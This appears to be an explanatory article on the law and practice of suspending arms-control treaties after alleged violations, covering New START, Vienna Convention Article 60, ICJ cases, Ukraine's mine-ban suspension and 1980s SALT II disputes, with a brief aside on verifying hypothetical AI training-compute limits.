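# Suspending observance of an arms-control treaty after alleged violations

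## What it means to suspend a treaty, and how arms limits are checked

On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending New START, the last treaty still limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of Russia and the United States. *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a note from the American Society of International Law, quotes him as saying in his speech that Russia was "not withdrawing". The Russian Foreign Ministry added that Russia would keep to the treaty's numerical limits for as long as the treaty ran. A week later Russia stopped sending the data and notices that helped the United States check those numbers.

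Suspending a treaty means halting some or all of its obligations for a time without ending the treaty, while withdrawing means leaving it permanently. The two can look much the same in practice, since a suspending state may stop everything that a withdrawing state would. But a suspending state keeps a legal tie to the treaty and can return to it more easily.

### Five responses

Suspension can be partial or full, and it sits among three other things that a state may do when it distrusts a treaty or finds it a burden:

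- A state that protests complains and goes on performing its duties. In 1983 the United States complained about a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which stood where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow one, and it stayed in the treaty, as Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, recount.
- In a partial suspension a state openly stops some duties and continues with the rest. It might turn inspectors away, for instance, but still report the size of its forces.
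- In a full suspension it openly stops performing the whole treaty. Lewis (2023), in *Nuclear stability for all put at risk by Putin's speech*, gives the precedent of 2007, when Russia suspended its part in the treaty on conventional forces in Europe.
- Withdrawal is a permanent exit, usually after notice. The United States gave six months' notice under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in February 2019 and was out by August.
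- Quiet non-compliance means breaking a duty while claiming to observe it. The Soviet Union denied for years that the Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation, and conceded the point only in 1989.

Innocent and guilty states alike will deny violating a treaty, so a denial gives the accuser very little evidence. Many of a treaty's verification procedures exist to distinguish the innocent from the guilty.

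What states do doesn't always fit one of these categories. Russia declared a full suspension in 2023 and stopped sending data, but it kept the numerical limits, so in practice the suspension looked partial. The United States then withheld the same kinds of data, but said this was a countermeasure and not a suspension. A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that the law excuses because it answers another state's wrong.

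### Why suspend, and why the other side objects

A state dissatisfied with a treaty may still prefer suspension to withdrawal because withdrawal is hard to undo. New START had only two parties, so it would have ended if either had withdrawn, and restoring it would have required writing and ratifying a new treaty. The US Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26 in December 2010, but nobody could have counted on the Senate to approve a new treaty in 2023. Lewis points out that suspension left Russia the option of returning to compliance later.

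Suspension is also quick. Article XIV of New START let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, but that party had to explain the events in writing and then wait three months. By contrast, Russia stopped sending notifications on 28 February 2023, the day it formally told Washington of the suspension. Speed was probably a smaller attraction here, though, than it would be under a treaty with a notice period of a year.

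A state may also suspend a treaty to apply pressure. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia could reverse its decision if Washington showed political will and made honest efforts towards "general de-escalation". An analysis in the online journal Lawfare reads this as an attempt to use the surviving legal tie as leverage over American policy on Ukraine. IDSA's *Implications of the New START Suspension* (2023), a commentary from an Indian defence institute, also suggests a pressure tactic but says the aim may have been to get the United States to carry out the treaty itself. The ministry's statement supports both readings, since it complains about both Ukraine and inspections. Under either reading, a state that has already left the treaty has less to bargain with. However, Lewis notes that Russia lost its own view of American warhead numbers, along with chances to raise its complaints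 directly.

The other state may well call the suspension itself a breach. New START had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause, and the Arms Control Association's *Putin’s Reckless Decision to "Suspend" New START* (2023) said the treaty did not permit Russia's step and called it a major violation. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) also treats the suspension as legally invalid, so every missing notice and every refused inspection was a new failure to comply. Russia answered that the United States was itself in material breach, meaning roughly that it had violated something essential to the treaty's purpose.

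If that accusation was sound, Russia had at least an argument for suspending its observance of the treaty; otherwise, it was breaching the treaty and calling the breach a suspension. New START gave no outside body the power to decide whether the accusation was sound, so each government acted on its own judgment.

### What an arms-control treaty contains

New START is a good example because it had nearly all the usual parts. It set three overall limits: 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Such numbers depend on counting rules. Each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry, so a party could be well within the 1,550 limit and own many more weapons.

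Some treaties add sublimits, which are lower ceilings within an overall limit for one type of weapon, one region or one class of activity. For example, a hypothetical treaty might allow each party 1,000 missiles, of which no more than 300 may be on mobile launchers. A party with 550 missiles in silos and 350 on mobile launchers has 900 in total, which is within the overall limit, but it violates the treaty because it is 50 above the sublimit. It can return to compliance only by reducing its mobile force, so scrapping silo missiles would not help.

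Negotiators write sublimits when some weapons worry them more than others. Mobile missiles are one example, because a state can move and hide them, and American officials in the 1980s were unsure how many the Soviet Union had built. The State Department's *START Treaty* text, from the 1991 agreement that preceded New START, allowed 6,000 warheads overall, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles. It also set separate ceilings of 1,100 warheads on mobile land-based missiles and 1,540 on heavy ones. New START dropped these sublimits and let each party choose its own mix. This made Russia's 2023 promise to respect the numerical limits easy to state, whereas a state suspending a treaty with many sublimits would have to say which of them it meant to keep.

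An arms limit is of little use if nobody can check it, and most of New START's text dealt with verification. Twice a year each side declared its totals and the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Between declarations, each side notified the other when a weapon moved or changed status, and each missile and bomber carried its own identifier. By February 2023 the two governments had exchanged 25,449 notifications.

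On-site inspections tested the declarations. Each side could carry out 18 a year. In the kind that dealt with deployed warheads, the host first declared how many warheads sat on each missile at the base; the inspectors then picked one missile and looked. They could do this for up to ten missiles a year. Ten sounds like very few, and some invented numbers help to show what it buys. Suppose a party has secretly put an extra warhead on one missile in ten, and inspectors choose at random. One look finds the cheating with a probability of 0.1. Ten looks find at least one bad missile with a probability of

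$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

If the party has cheated on only one missile in fifty, the chance of detection falls to about 0.18. This estimate assumes that the host cannot remove the extra warheads before the inspectors arrive. A small sample therefore protects fairly well against large-scale cheating but poorly against small-scale cheating. It may still discourage false declarations, as the State Department claims, because a government cannot know beforehand which missile the inspectors will choose.

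States also monitor each other from outside with their own satellites, radars and other intelligence tools, which treaties call national technical means. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a December 2011 report for the US Congress, notes that the United States and Russia would run these systems with or without a treaty. One party therefore cannot end the other's monitoring by suspending a treaty, but it can make that monitoring harder. Article X of New START forbade each party to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its weapons from them, and a state that regards the whole treaty as suspended may regard those promises as suspended too.

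Once the inspections and declarations had stopped, it became clearer how much these tools could establish on their own. In its report on 2024, the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits. It could not say whether Russia had stayed under 1,550 deployed warheads throughout the year, and thought a small excess was possible. The department also acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the doubt, so the suspension added to uncertainty that had always existed.

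Monitoring what a party does is separate from judging whether it has complied with the treaty. The Congressional Research Service describes the final evaluation as essentially political, because leaders must decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation and whether the violation matters. They may then issue a non-compliance finding, a formal statement that the other party is not meeting its obligations.

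To handle disputes, treaties set up a consultative commission, a standing body in which the parties raise complaints in private. New START's version was the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. Such a commission cannot rule that a party has broken the treaty, but its members explain their actions, negotiate and sometimes agree on a technical fix. One such fix concerned a Russian missile in the 2000s. START barred the parties from adding warheads to an existing type of missile, and a new type had to differ substantially from the old. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf judge that this would normally have been a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not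 otherwise have deployed. The United States chose not to press the point. The commission agreed that paint on the launcher and a red box on the front of the missile's container would distinguish the new missile from the old.

The solution worked because both governments wanted one. Podvig and Woolf conclude from this and two other disputes that political will matters more than technical evidence. They chose the three cases as illustrations, so their conclusion is a judgment rather than a measured result. It does fit what happens in a full suspension. Attending the commission is a treaty duty, so a state that suspends all its duties also stops attending the meetings where the two sides might have settled their dispute.

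The last standard part sets out how the treaty can end. New START had a withdrawal clause and a ten-year term that could be extended once, by five years. It expired on 5 February 2026, as the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) confirmed.

### Breakout time

No verification system detects every violation, so governments have had to decide how much detection is enough. In the 1970s American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. The Reagan administration's standard of "effective verification" also called for detecting smaller violations that warranted a political response. The Congressional Research Service found the two standards quite similar in practice. Both depend on detecting violations early enough to respond.

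Breakout time is how long a party that stops complying needs to gain the capability the treaty was meant to prevent. It depends heavily on what the treaty lets the parties keep. New START counted deployed warheads but not those in storage, and the Russian news agency TASS uses the term "breakout potential" for stored warheads that a state could deploy relatively quickly. If the treaty had required both sides to destroy those warheads, breakout would have taken far longer, because either side would have had to build new ones.

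The other side's security depends on how breakout time compares with the time it needs to notice and react. Suppose one party needs twelve months to load enough stored warheads to change the balance, while its rival needs three months to notice and six more to match the move. The rival has three months to spare. If a suspension ends inspections and data exchange, and noticing takes seven months instead of three, the rival needs thirteen months in total and is a month too late. These figures are also invented, but they show how a suspension that affects only verification can make the other side less secure, even before anyone loads an extra warhead.

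How much damage a violation does depends on the forces that remain. Podvig and Woolf argue that the two countries normally designed their treaties to survive a significant violation and still leave time for an adequate response. When each side has thousands of warheads, a few dozen extra may change very little. A treaty that bans a weapon outright, or limits it to near zero, leaves much less room for violations.

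### Limits on AI training

The proposed artificial intelligence limits discussed here apply to the training run, the computation that produces an AI model from data. Engineers measure a run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP here means the total for the run, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second for 100 days, the run totals about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 20,000 such chips would reach that total in 50 days. A training limit would cap the total, and the parties would need some equivalent of declarations and inspections to check compliance. No binding international limit on training exists, only draft texts, and no state has ever had such a limit to suspend.

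## What the law of treaties allows after a breach

New START had no suspension clause, so any right to suspend it after a breach had to come from the general law of treaties. Most of that law is now in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which came into force in January 1980 and has 119 parties. Article 60 of the convention deals with breach.

The International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists, drafted the text. According to its *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, issued with a commentary in 1966, some jurists thought mainly of the innocent party. Because international law had no effective way to enforce a treaty for that party, it needed the power to drop one that its partner was breaking. Others feared that a state tired of a treaty would allege a trivial or invented breach as a pretext for leaving. Article 60 addresses both concerns by letting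 the victim act on its own, but only after a serious breach, and Article 65 adds a procedure.

### Material breach

Article 60(3) of the Convention defines a "material" breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose.

A government repudiates a treaty, roughly, when it rejects its obligations without a legal ground. The other side then needs no evidence of hidden weapons, because announcing the repudiation is itself the breach. If state A suspends a treaty because it wrongly believes state B cheated, A may itself have repudiated the treaty, and B can then invoke Article 60 against A.

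A treaty's essential provisions can include more than those that touch its central purposes. The drafters rejected the word "fundamental" because it might have covered only those provisions, while a state may have joined largely because of ancillary provisions that it thought essential to making the treaty work. Inspection clauses are an example. They don't limit weapons, but a government might never have accepted the limits without them, so a party that persistently turns inspectors away could be in material breach even if its missile numbers comply with the treaty.

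The law is less clear when a party violates an essential provision only slightly. Under the definition, whether a breach is material depends on the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation. If a treaty exists to limit each side to 1,550 warheads and one side has 1,551, a literal reader would call the breach material. *Material Breach and its Exception* (Chatinakrob, 2018) follows scholars who require a substantial violation. That view seems more sensible, but an accuser who wants to act can still cite the text. In 1967, before the Convention existed, Ceylon complained at the United Nations that states would often struggle to determine whether a breach was material, according to a record kept by AALCO, an Asian and African legal organisation.

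Even a proven material breach doesn't automatically suspend a treaty. The injured state may "invoke" the breach as a ground for suspension, a phrase the International Law Commission chose to make clear that a state has no right simply to declare a treaty terminated. If the other party denies the breach, or denies that it was material, the two must try to settle the dispute peacefully.

### Treaties with two parties and with many

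When a treaty has only two parties and one of them commits a material breach, Article 60(1) lets the other rely on that breach to end the treaty, or to suspend all or part of it.

With more parties, a state that stops performing may harm others that have done nothing wrong. Article 60(2) therefore has three rules:

- Under 60(2)(a), all the other parties together may suspend or terminate the treaty, either towards the violator alone or among everybody. They must be unanimous.
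- Under 60(2)(b), a party that the breach specially affects may act alone, but it may only suspend, and only between itself and the violator.
- Under 60(2)(c), any party except the violator may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, towards everybody. This applies only if the treaty is of such a character that a material breach by one party radically changes the position of every party as regards further performance.

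The rule in 60(2)(c) exists because the other two rules work badly for arms control. If ten states promise not to build a certain missile and one of them builds it, a threatened neighbour could suspend its promise towards the violator under 60(2)(b). But if the neighbour then built the missile, it would break its promise to the other eight states. Under 60(2)(a), it would first have to persuade all eight to agree to a suspension, and some of them may be far from the danger.

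Canada objected to this gap in an early draft and wanted an exception for any treaty in which the parties agree to refrain from some action. In his 1966 report to the International Law Commission, the special rapporteur Humphrey Waldock considered that too broad. He reasoned that when many states forbid something, one violation usually doesn't make it less desirable for the rest to keep observing the ban. But he accepted that some treaties are different, such as disarmament treaties, because a breach by one party tends to undermine the whole regime. An earlier rapporteur, Gerald Fitzmaurice, had called such treaties interdependent, meaning that each party's duty to perform depends on performance by the others.

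Waldock suggested letting any party suspend or withdraw if a violation frustrated the treaty's purpose for everyone. The Commission kept the right to suspend alone but dropped the right to withdraw. In its final commentary, it again named disarmament treaties and explained that without the rule, a state might have no lawful way to defend itself while the violator armed. The rule's connection with disarmament is therefore well documented, although Article 60 does not use the word.

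An accused state can still argue under 60(2)(c) that the breach was not material, or that the treaty is not of the required kind. For example, a ban on a weapon that only neighbours can use against each other may not link every party's security to every other's. The accuser can only suspend the treaty, however long the violation lasts. Ghana complained during the drafting that a victim that could not persuade the others to terminate would, in theory, have to remain a party. A state that wants to leave permanently must normally use the treaty's withdrawal clause.

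All these rules apply only by default, because Article 60(4) preserves any provisions a treaty has for responding to a breach. Negotiators can therefore write their own system. They might name the body that decides whether a breach has happened, list the permitted responses in order of severity, or set deadlines measured in weeks.

Under an exception in Article 60(5), a state may not respond to a breach by suspending provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character, in particular bans on reprisals against protected people. Switzerland proposed this exception at the conference that adopted the Convention. These provisions protect prisoners, civilians and refugees, who should not lose that protection because a government breached the treaty. The exception clearly does not cover a limit on missile numbers, but a ban on a weapon that mostly maims civilians is harder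 to classify.

### Notice, delay and the way back

A state that wants to suspend a treaty must notify the other parties under Article 65, stating what it proposes to do and why. The notice must be in writing, so a speech is not enough. The Commission observed that governments sometimes publicly threaten to denounce a treaty at moments of tension, and it wanted a formal act addressed to the other parties. The state must then wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency", and may proceed if no party has objected.

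An objection lengthens the timetable. If state A gives notice on 1 March that it will stop admitting inspectors, and state B objects on 1 April, the two must look for a solution through the peaceful means listed in the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration. If they have found none by 1 April of the following year, either can start conciliation under Article 66. The conciliators then have a further year to report, and their report is not binding. A cheating state with a breakout time of twelve months could break out before the conciliation started.

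Sweden asked during the drafting whether this procedure was fast enough for the urgent problem of breach. The United Kingdom feared that states would allege breaches just to escape a treaty, and wanted the accused state to be able to demand independent adjudication before the accuser could rely on the breach. The Commission thought compulsory recourse to a court was unrealistic because too few governments would accept it. If the parties reached deadlock, the Commission wrote in its commentary, each government would have "to appreciate the situation and to act as good faith demands". A state may therefore have to wait before acting on its own judgment of a breach, but the procedure can't prevent it from acting.

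A state that delays its response to a breach may lose the right to suspend the treaty. Under Article 45, it loses that right if, after learning the facts, it either expressly agrees that the treaty continues in operation or acquiesces through its conduct. This protects the accused state from an accuser that revives an old complaint when the treaty becomes inconvenient. A state that keeps performing the treaty while it negotiates should therefore protest in writing and reserve its rights.

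A suspending state may prefer to keep most of the treaty in force. Under Article 44, a state that has a ground for suspension must normally apply it to the whole treaty. If the ground concerns only particular clauses, the state may suspend those clauses alone, provided that they are separable, that they were not an essential basis of the other side's consent, and that continuing the rest would not be unjust. But Article 44 makes an exception for breach, because Article 60 already allows suspension "in whole or in part". The victim of a material breach can therefore stop inspections and keep the ceilings without meeting those conditions. A state that relies on changed circumstances has to meet them, and a partner that accepted the ceilings only because of the inspections would have a strong objection.

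A treaty continues to exist while it is suspended. Article 72 releases the parties from performance but leaves their legal relations otherwise intact, and it requires them to refrain from acts tending to obstruct a resumption. This is stricter than the Commission's draft, which covered only acts tending to make resumption impossible. A state that has lawfully suspended a missile treaty may stop sending data, but it would have more trouble justifying destroying the records it would need to start again. It is less clear whether the state may build above the treaty's ceiling, because the suspension lifts the ceiling but a large enough build-up could make a return to it unrealistic.

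### Which rules bind the United States

The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it, so it doesn't apply as a treaty between Washington and Moscow. A rule in the Convention binds the two countries only if it is also custom, the unwritten law that arises from the general practice of states.

The International Court of Justice first addressed the breach rules as custom in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate, which the UN General Assembly ended in 1966 because of South Africa's conduct. The Security Council asked the Court about the legal consequences. According to Chatinakrob, the Court found that the Convention's rules on breach codified existing custom in many respects. It treated the Assembly's resolution as the exercise of a right to end a relationship after deliberate and persistent violations that destroyed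 the relationship's object and purpose.

Two other points in the opinion help an accusing state. The Court held that a treaty's silence about such a right does not exclude it, since the right comes from general law. By that reasoning, New START's lack of a suspension clause did not by itself prevent a party from suspending it. The Court also rejected the argument that a political body must leave the finding of a breach to judges. But the facts were extreme, and the General Assembly made the finding, rather than one government judging its rival.

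In its 1997 judgment on a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice repeated that Articles 60 to 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties reflect customary international law in many respects. The United States had endorsed the rule on breach of two-party treaties in its comments on the draft convention.

The procedure in Article 65 is less clearly custom. In the 1997 judgment, the Court recorded that Hungary and Slovakia agreed that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect custom and contain principles based on good faith. Chatinakrob takes this to mean that Article 65 is custom, but the Court was reporting the parties' shared view. A year later, in *Racke*, the European Court of Justice held that the specific procedural requirements of Article 65 are not custom. *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), a Lieber Institute article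 by the Geneva law professor Robert Kolb, takes the middle position that custom requires a state to consult the other parties but does not impose the Convention's stricter constraints. On that view, the United States would have to give notice and consult, but the exact three-month period might not bind it.

No equally clear ruling supports Articles 44 and 45, although the idea that a state can lose a right by acquiescence is old and general. The duty not to obstruct resumption has a stronger basis, because the Commission thought it implicit in the concept of suspension and in the duty to perform treaties in good faith, which binds every state.

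### Changed circumstances and countermeasures

A state can also try to suspend a treaty without accusing its partner of a breach. Article 62 allows this after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state can't rely on a change that its own breach produced.

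The conditions are strict because circumstances always change. The Commission reported in 1966 that almost all modern jurists accepted the principle, "however reluctantly", and wanted it kept within narrow limits. Since the Convention came into force, no international tribunal has found the conditions met, according to the Lieber Institute article. In Racke, the closest case, the European Court of Justice found no manifest error in the European Community's decision to suspend trade concessions to Yugoslavia when war broke out there in 1991. However, that standard of review was lenient, and the court was the Community's own.

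A state that takes a countermeasure does accuse its partner, but it accepts that the treaty still binds it and claims only to be excused for not performing. The International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty but carry great weight with courts and governments:

- The purpose must be to make the other state comply. Punishment doesn't qualify.
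- The measure must be proportionate to the injury, taking account of how serious the wrong was and which rights are at stake.
- The injured state must first demand compliance, then announce its decision and offer to negotiate. It may take urgent measures to preserve its rights before the announcement and the offer.
- As far as possible the measure must allow the state to resume performance later, and it must end once the other state complies.

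Some duties are out of bounds altogether, including the ban on the use of force and the humanitarian rules against reprisals.

A state can take countermeasures in response to any breach, material or not, without a three-month wait. They suit a matching response. If A withholds its missile data, for example, B can withhold the same data until A resumes supplying it. But a countermeasure excuses non-performance only towards the wrongdoer. In the ten-state example, the neighbour that built the missile as a countermeasure would still breach its obligations to the eight innocent parties, so it would need to rely on Article 60(2)(c). The Commission also warned that a state which takes countermeasures on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If the assessment is wrong, the state has no excuse for its breach.

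| | Material breach (Article 60) | Fundamental change of circumstances (Article 62) | Countermeasure (2001 articles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | A party repudiated the treaty or violated an essential provision | An unforeseen change removed an essential basis of consent and radically transformed the remaining duties | Another state broke any duty that it owed to the injured state |
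| What the state may do | Suspend in whole or in part; terminate if the treaty has two parties | Suspend, withdraw or terminate, normally for the whole treaty | Stop performing certain duties towards the wrongdoer |
| Effect on those duties | Performance stops being due during the suspension | Performance stops being due | They still bind, but the law excuses the non-performance |
| Procedure | Written notice with reasons, normally three months' wait, talks if anyone objects | The same | Demand for compliance, announcement, offer to negotiate; faster if urgent |
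| Main limits | Humanitarian provisions; loss of the right by acquiescence | Boundary treaties; changes that the state's own breach caused | Proportionality; reversibility; duties that are out of bounds |

A government may prefer to plead both suspension and a countermeasure, but the two pleas conflict. A state that pleads suspension denies that it has to perform the treaty for the time being, while one that pleads a countermeasure concedes that it does.

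### When judges review a state's own verdict

The Danube case involved several of these arguments. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams and locks at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary suspended and then abandoned much of its share of the work in 1989, citing dangers to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. Czechoslovakia prepared a substitute project on its own territory. Hungary announced in May 1992 that it was terminating the treaty, and Czechoslovakia diverted most of the river that October.

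Hungary argued that it had suspended only the works, not the treaty. The International Court of Justice rejected this because Hungary's conduct showed that it was unwilling to comply with at least some of the treaty. Hungary also pleaded a state of necessity, which excuses a breach when it is the only way for a state to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The Court accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but found that the perils were long-term and uncertain, that Hungary had other means of dealing with them, and that merely fearing a peril was not enough. It added that the state concerned is not the sole judge of whether the conditions for necessity are met.

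A state's response to a breach can be unlawful even when its accusation is true. Czechoslovakia had a real grievance because Hungary had abandoned the works, but the Court also ruled against Czechoslovakia's main response, diverting the Danube. It held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common river.

Hungary's attempt to terminate the treaty failed partly because it acted too early. The headnote of the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Project* (1997) records that the Court distinguished the unlawful diversion from the building work that prepared for it. Hungary gave notice in May, five months before the diversion, so the breach had not yet occurred. It also gave only six days' notice, and its own earlier breach counted against it. The Court held that the treaty was still in force although both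 sides had broken it.

The point about preparation matters most for arms control. A government that sees a rival digging foundations or ordering components wants to act before the weapon exists, but under this judgment it may be too early to allege a breach unless the treaty bans the preparations themselves.

In an Interim Accord of 1995, Greece promised not to object if its northern neighbour applied to join international organisations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In 2008 it objected to the neighbour's admission to NATO. The International Court of Justice found in 2011, by fifteen votes to one, that Greece had broken its promise, as the International Law Observer reports.

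Greece had accused Macedonia of several violations and offered three defences, which Judge Simma (2011) sets out in a separate opinion, *Application of Interim Accord*. Greece argued that it had responded to material breaches, that it had taken a countermeasure, and that it could withhold its own performance because Macedonia had withheld the matching performance. Lawyers call this last argument the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, the defence of the unperformed contract.

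The Court rejected all three. It found only one violation, an army unit's use of a disputed symbol, which had ended in 2004. It did not consider the violation material, and Greece had not shown that its objection in 2008 was a response to it. Greece also could not claim that it had objected to make Macedonia stop using the symbol, because the use had already ended. A state that acts on its own judgment would be wise to identify the breach in writing at the time and link its response to it, because an explanation put together for a later lawsuit may not persuade anyone.

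The International Court of Justice (2011) left open whether the defence of the unperformed contract is still part of international law, because it found that Greece had not met even the conditions Greece itself had proposed for the defence. Its predecessor also left the question undecided in 1937, when Belgium raised a similar argument over the waters of the Meuse. This uncertainty may appeal to parties to arms-control treaties, because a broad version of the doctrine, if valid, would let a state withhold data when another party had failed to provide it, without having to prove a material breach or meet the conditions for a countermeasure.

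No international court appears ever to have ruled on the suspension of an arms-control treaty, and the nearest cases concern other questions. The Marshall Islands sued nuclear-armed states over the duty to negotiate disarmament, and the International Court of Justice dismissed the claims in 2016 without ruling on their substance. In the United States, a federal court in 2002 dismissed a domestic-law challenge by members of Congress to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Governments have since argued about breach and suspension under the treaties on conventional forces and intermediate-range missiles and under New START, but no judge has reviewed their arguments.

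An international court can decide a dispute only if the states involved have consented, and arms-control treaties usually send disputes to a consultative commission. Where states have agreed to arbitration, tribunals have been willing to examine a claim of breach closely. In 2015 Croatia tried to terminate an arbitration agreement with Slovenia after leaks revealed secret contacts between Slovenia's agent and the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed. Chatinakrob notes that the tribunal held it had jurisdiction to decide whether Croatia had acted validly. It found that Slovenia had broken the agreement but that replacing the arbitrators concerned could repair the damage, so Croatia was not entitled to terminate the agreement.

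### Ukraine and the ban on anti-personnel mines

Ukraine has tried to suspend a treaty because of the conduct of a state that never joined it. On 17 July 2025 Ukraine suspended the operation of the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention (the Ottawa Convention) and notified the other parties through the UN Secretary-General. Russia had repeatedly used anti-personnel mines against Ukraine, and Ukraine did not want to keep fighting under a restriction that did not bind Russia.

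The Ottawa Convention on anti-personnel mines has no suspension clause. A party may withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months run out, Article 20(3) postpones the withdrawal until the conflict ends. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which border Russia but were at peace, could therefore withdraw in the ordinary way, while Ukraine could not, although it had the most immediate military reason to leave.

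Ukraine could not use Article 60 because Russia was not a party to the treaty and so could not breach it. The Lieber Institute article argues that even if Russia had been a party, the humanitarian exception in Article 60(5) would probably have prevented a suspension. Ukraine appears to have relied on Article 62 instead. The argument for Ukraine is that it joined on the implied condition that it would not have to fight a mine-using aggressor without mines of its own. The war since 2022 could be a fundamental change that removed this condition. The Lieber Institute article reads Article 62 as excluding only changes that the parties actually foresaw, so it does not matter whether Ukraine could have foreseen such a war.

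The opposing case is at least as strong. The parties promised "never under any circumstances" to use these mines, and the wartime rule shows that they had considered war. It was also known that Russia had not joined the treaty. A lawyer arguing against Ukraine would say that it took a known risk. Ukraine's lawyer might reply that the drafters foresaw war in general but not an invasion on this scale by a state outside the treaty.

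A state might also invoke self-defence to justify suspension. The International Law Commission's *Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, a 2008 draft that the Commission later revised, would entitle a state defending itself to suspend a treaty that is incompatible with its self-defence. However, the draft also keeps a treaty in operation during war if the treaty expressly says so, and it lists treaties on the law of armed conflict among those whose subject matter implies that they continue. The mine ban is partly a treaty of that kind and partly a disarmament treaty, so the draft doesn't settle whether a state could suspend it in self-defence.

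Switzerland and several other parties formally objected. The Swiss government condemned Russia's invasion and its use of mines, but held that suspending the Convention during an armed conflict was incompatible with both the Convention and the law of treaties. It also held that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect. In the final report of their December 2025 meeting, the parties concluded that the Convention does not permit suspension and called on Ukraine to stay engaged "as a State Party".

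The Lieber Institute article reads the withdrawal clause slightly more leniently. On its reading, a state that may leave altogether may also suspend, as long as it respects the conditions for leaving. Ukraine's suspension would then be valid but would not take effect until the war ended, when Ukraine would need it much less. The article also finds that the depositary never addressed Ukraine's argument about changed circumstances, and that it is uncertain whether Article 62 applies. Even a good argument would not have suspended the Convention at once, because Ukraine still had to go through the other parties. The article concluded that, as of April 2026, Ukraine remained bound by the ban.

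## Three American accusations against the Soviet Union in the 1980s

In December 1985 President Ronald Reagan told Congress that the Soviet Union had violated seven arms-control and security agreements and had likely violated an eighth. He reaffirmed most of these findings early in 1987, in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. Three of the disputes ended differently. The United States stopped observing SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, but kept observing a limit on the size of nuclear tests while the two governments worked out how to measure them. It also kept observing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that its radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty.

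Of the three treaties, only the ABM Treaty was legally in force at the time. The Senate had approved neither SALT II nor the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and the two governments had only said they would respect the limits. A state that has signed but not ratified a treaty has a weaker duty, roughly to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it won't join. Reagan's reports allowed for this difference by accusing the Soviet Union of violating a "legal obligation under, or political commitment to" the agreements. Because SALT II was not in force, Reagan could also drop its limits without having to prove a material breach.

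### SALT II and its nested ceilings

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. The text, in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, set four ceilings, each inside the one before:

- 2,400 launchers and bombers in total, falling to 2,250 from January 1981. This covered launchers of intercontinental missiles, launchers of submarine missiles, and heavy bombers.
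- 1,320 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. A multiple-warhead missile here means one that can send each warhead to a separate target.
- 1,200 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, without the bombers.
- 820 launchers of multiple-warhead missiles on land.

A new multiple-warhead missile in a silo counted towards all four ceilings, while a bomber with cruise missiles counted only towards the overall total and the 1,320 limit. A party at the 1,320 limit could add another such bomber only by giving up a multiple-warhead launcher or another cruise-missile bomber.

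When it signed the treaty, the Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers on land, 950 on submarines and 156 heavy bombers, a total of 2,504. The American total was 2,283. To meet the treaty's limit of 2,250, the Soviet Union would have had to remove 254 and the United States 33, but the treaty never entered into force, so neither had a legal duty to start.

American officials nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of having too many launchers and bombers. *Nuclear weapons*, a 1986 survey by Norris, Cochran and colleagues for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, gives estimates that add up to 2,505, almost exactly the 1979 figure. But these leave out 30 old Bison bombers, which the Soviet Union said it had converted into refuelling tankers and the United States said still counted. Under SALT II, a converted bomber stopped counting only if visible changes showed that it could no longer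 do a bomber's job, and the survey lists only 15 of the recent conversions as confirmed. By these estimates, the Soviet total had grown by one since 1979 if the Bisons were excluded, or by 31 if they were included.

### The SS-25 and the encrypted test data

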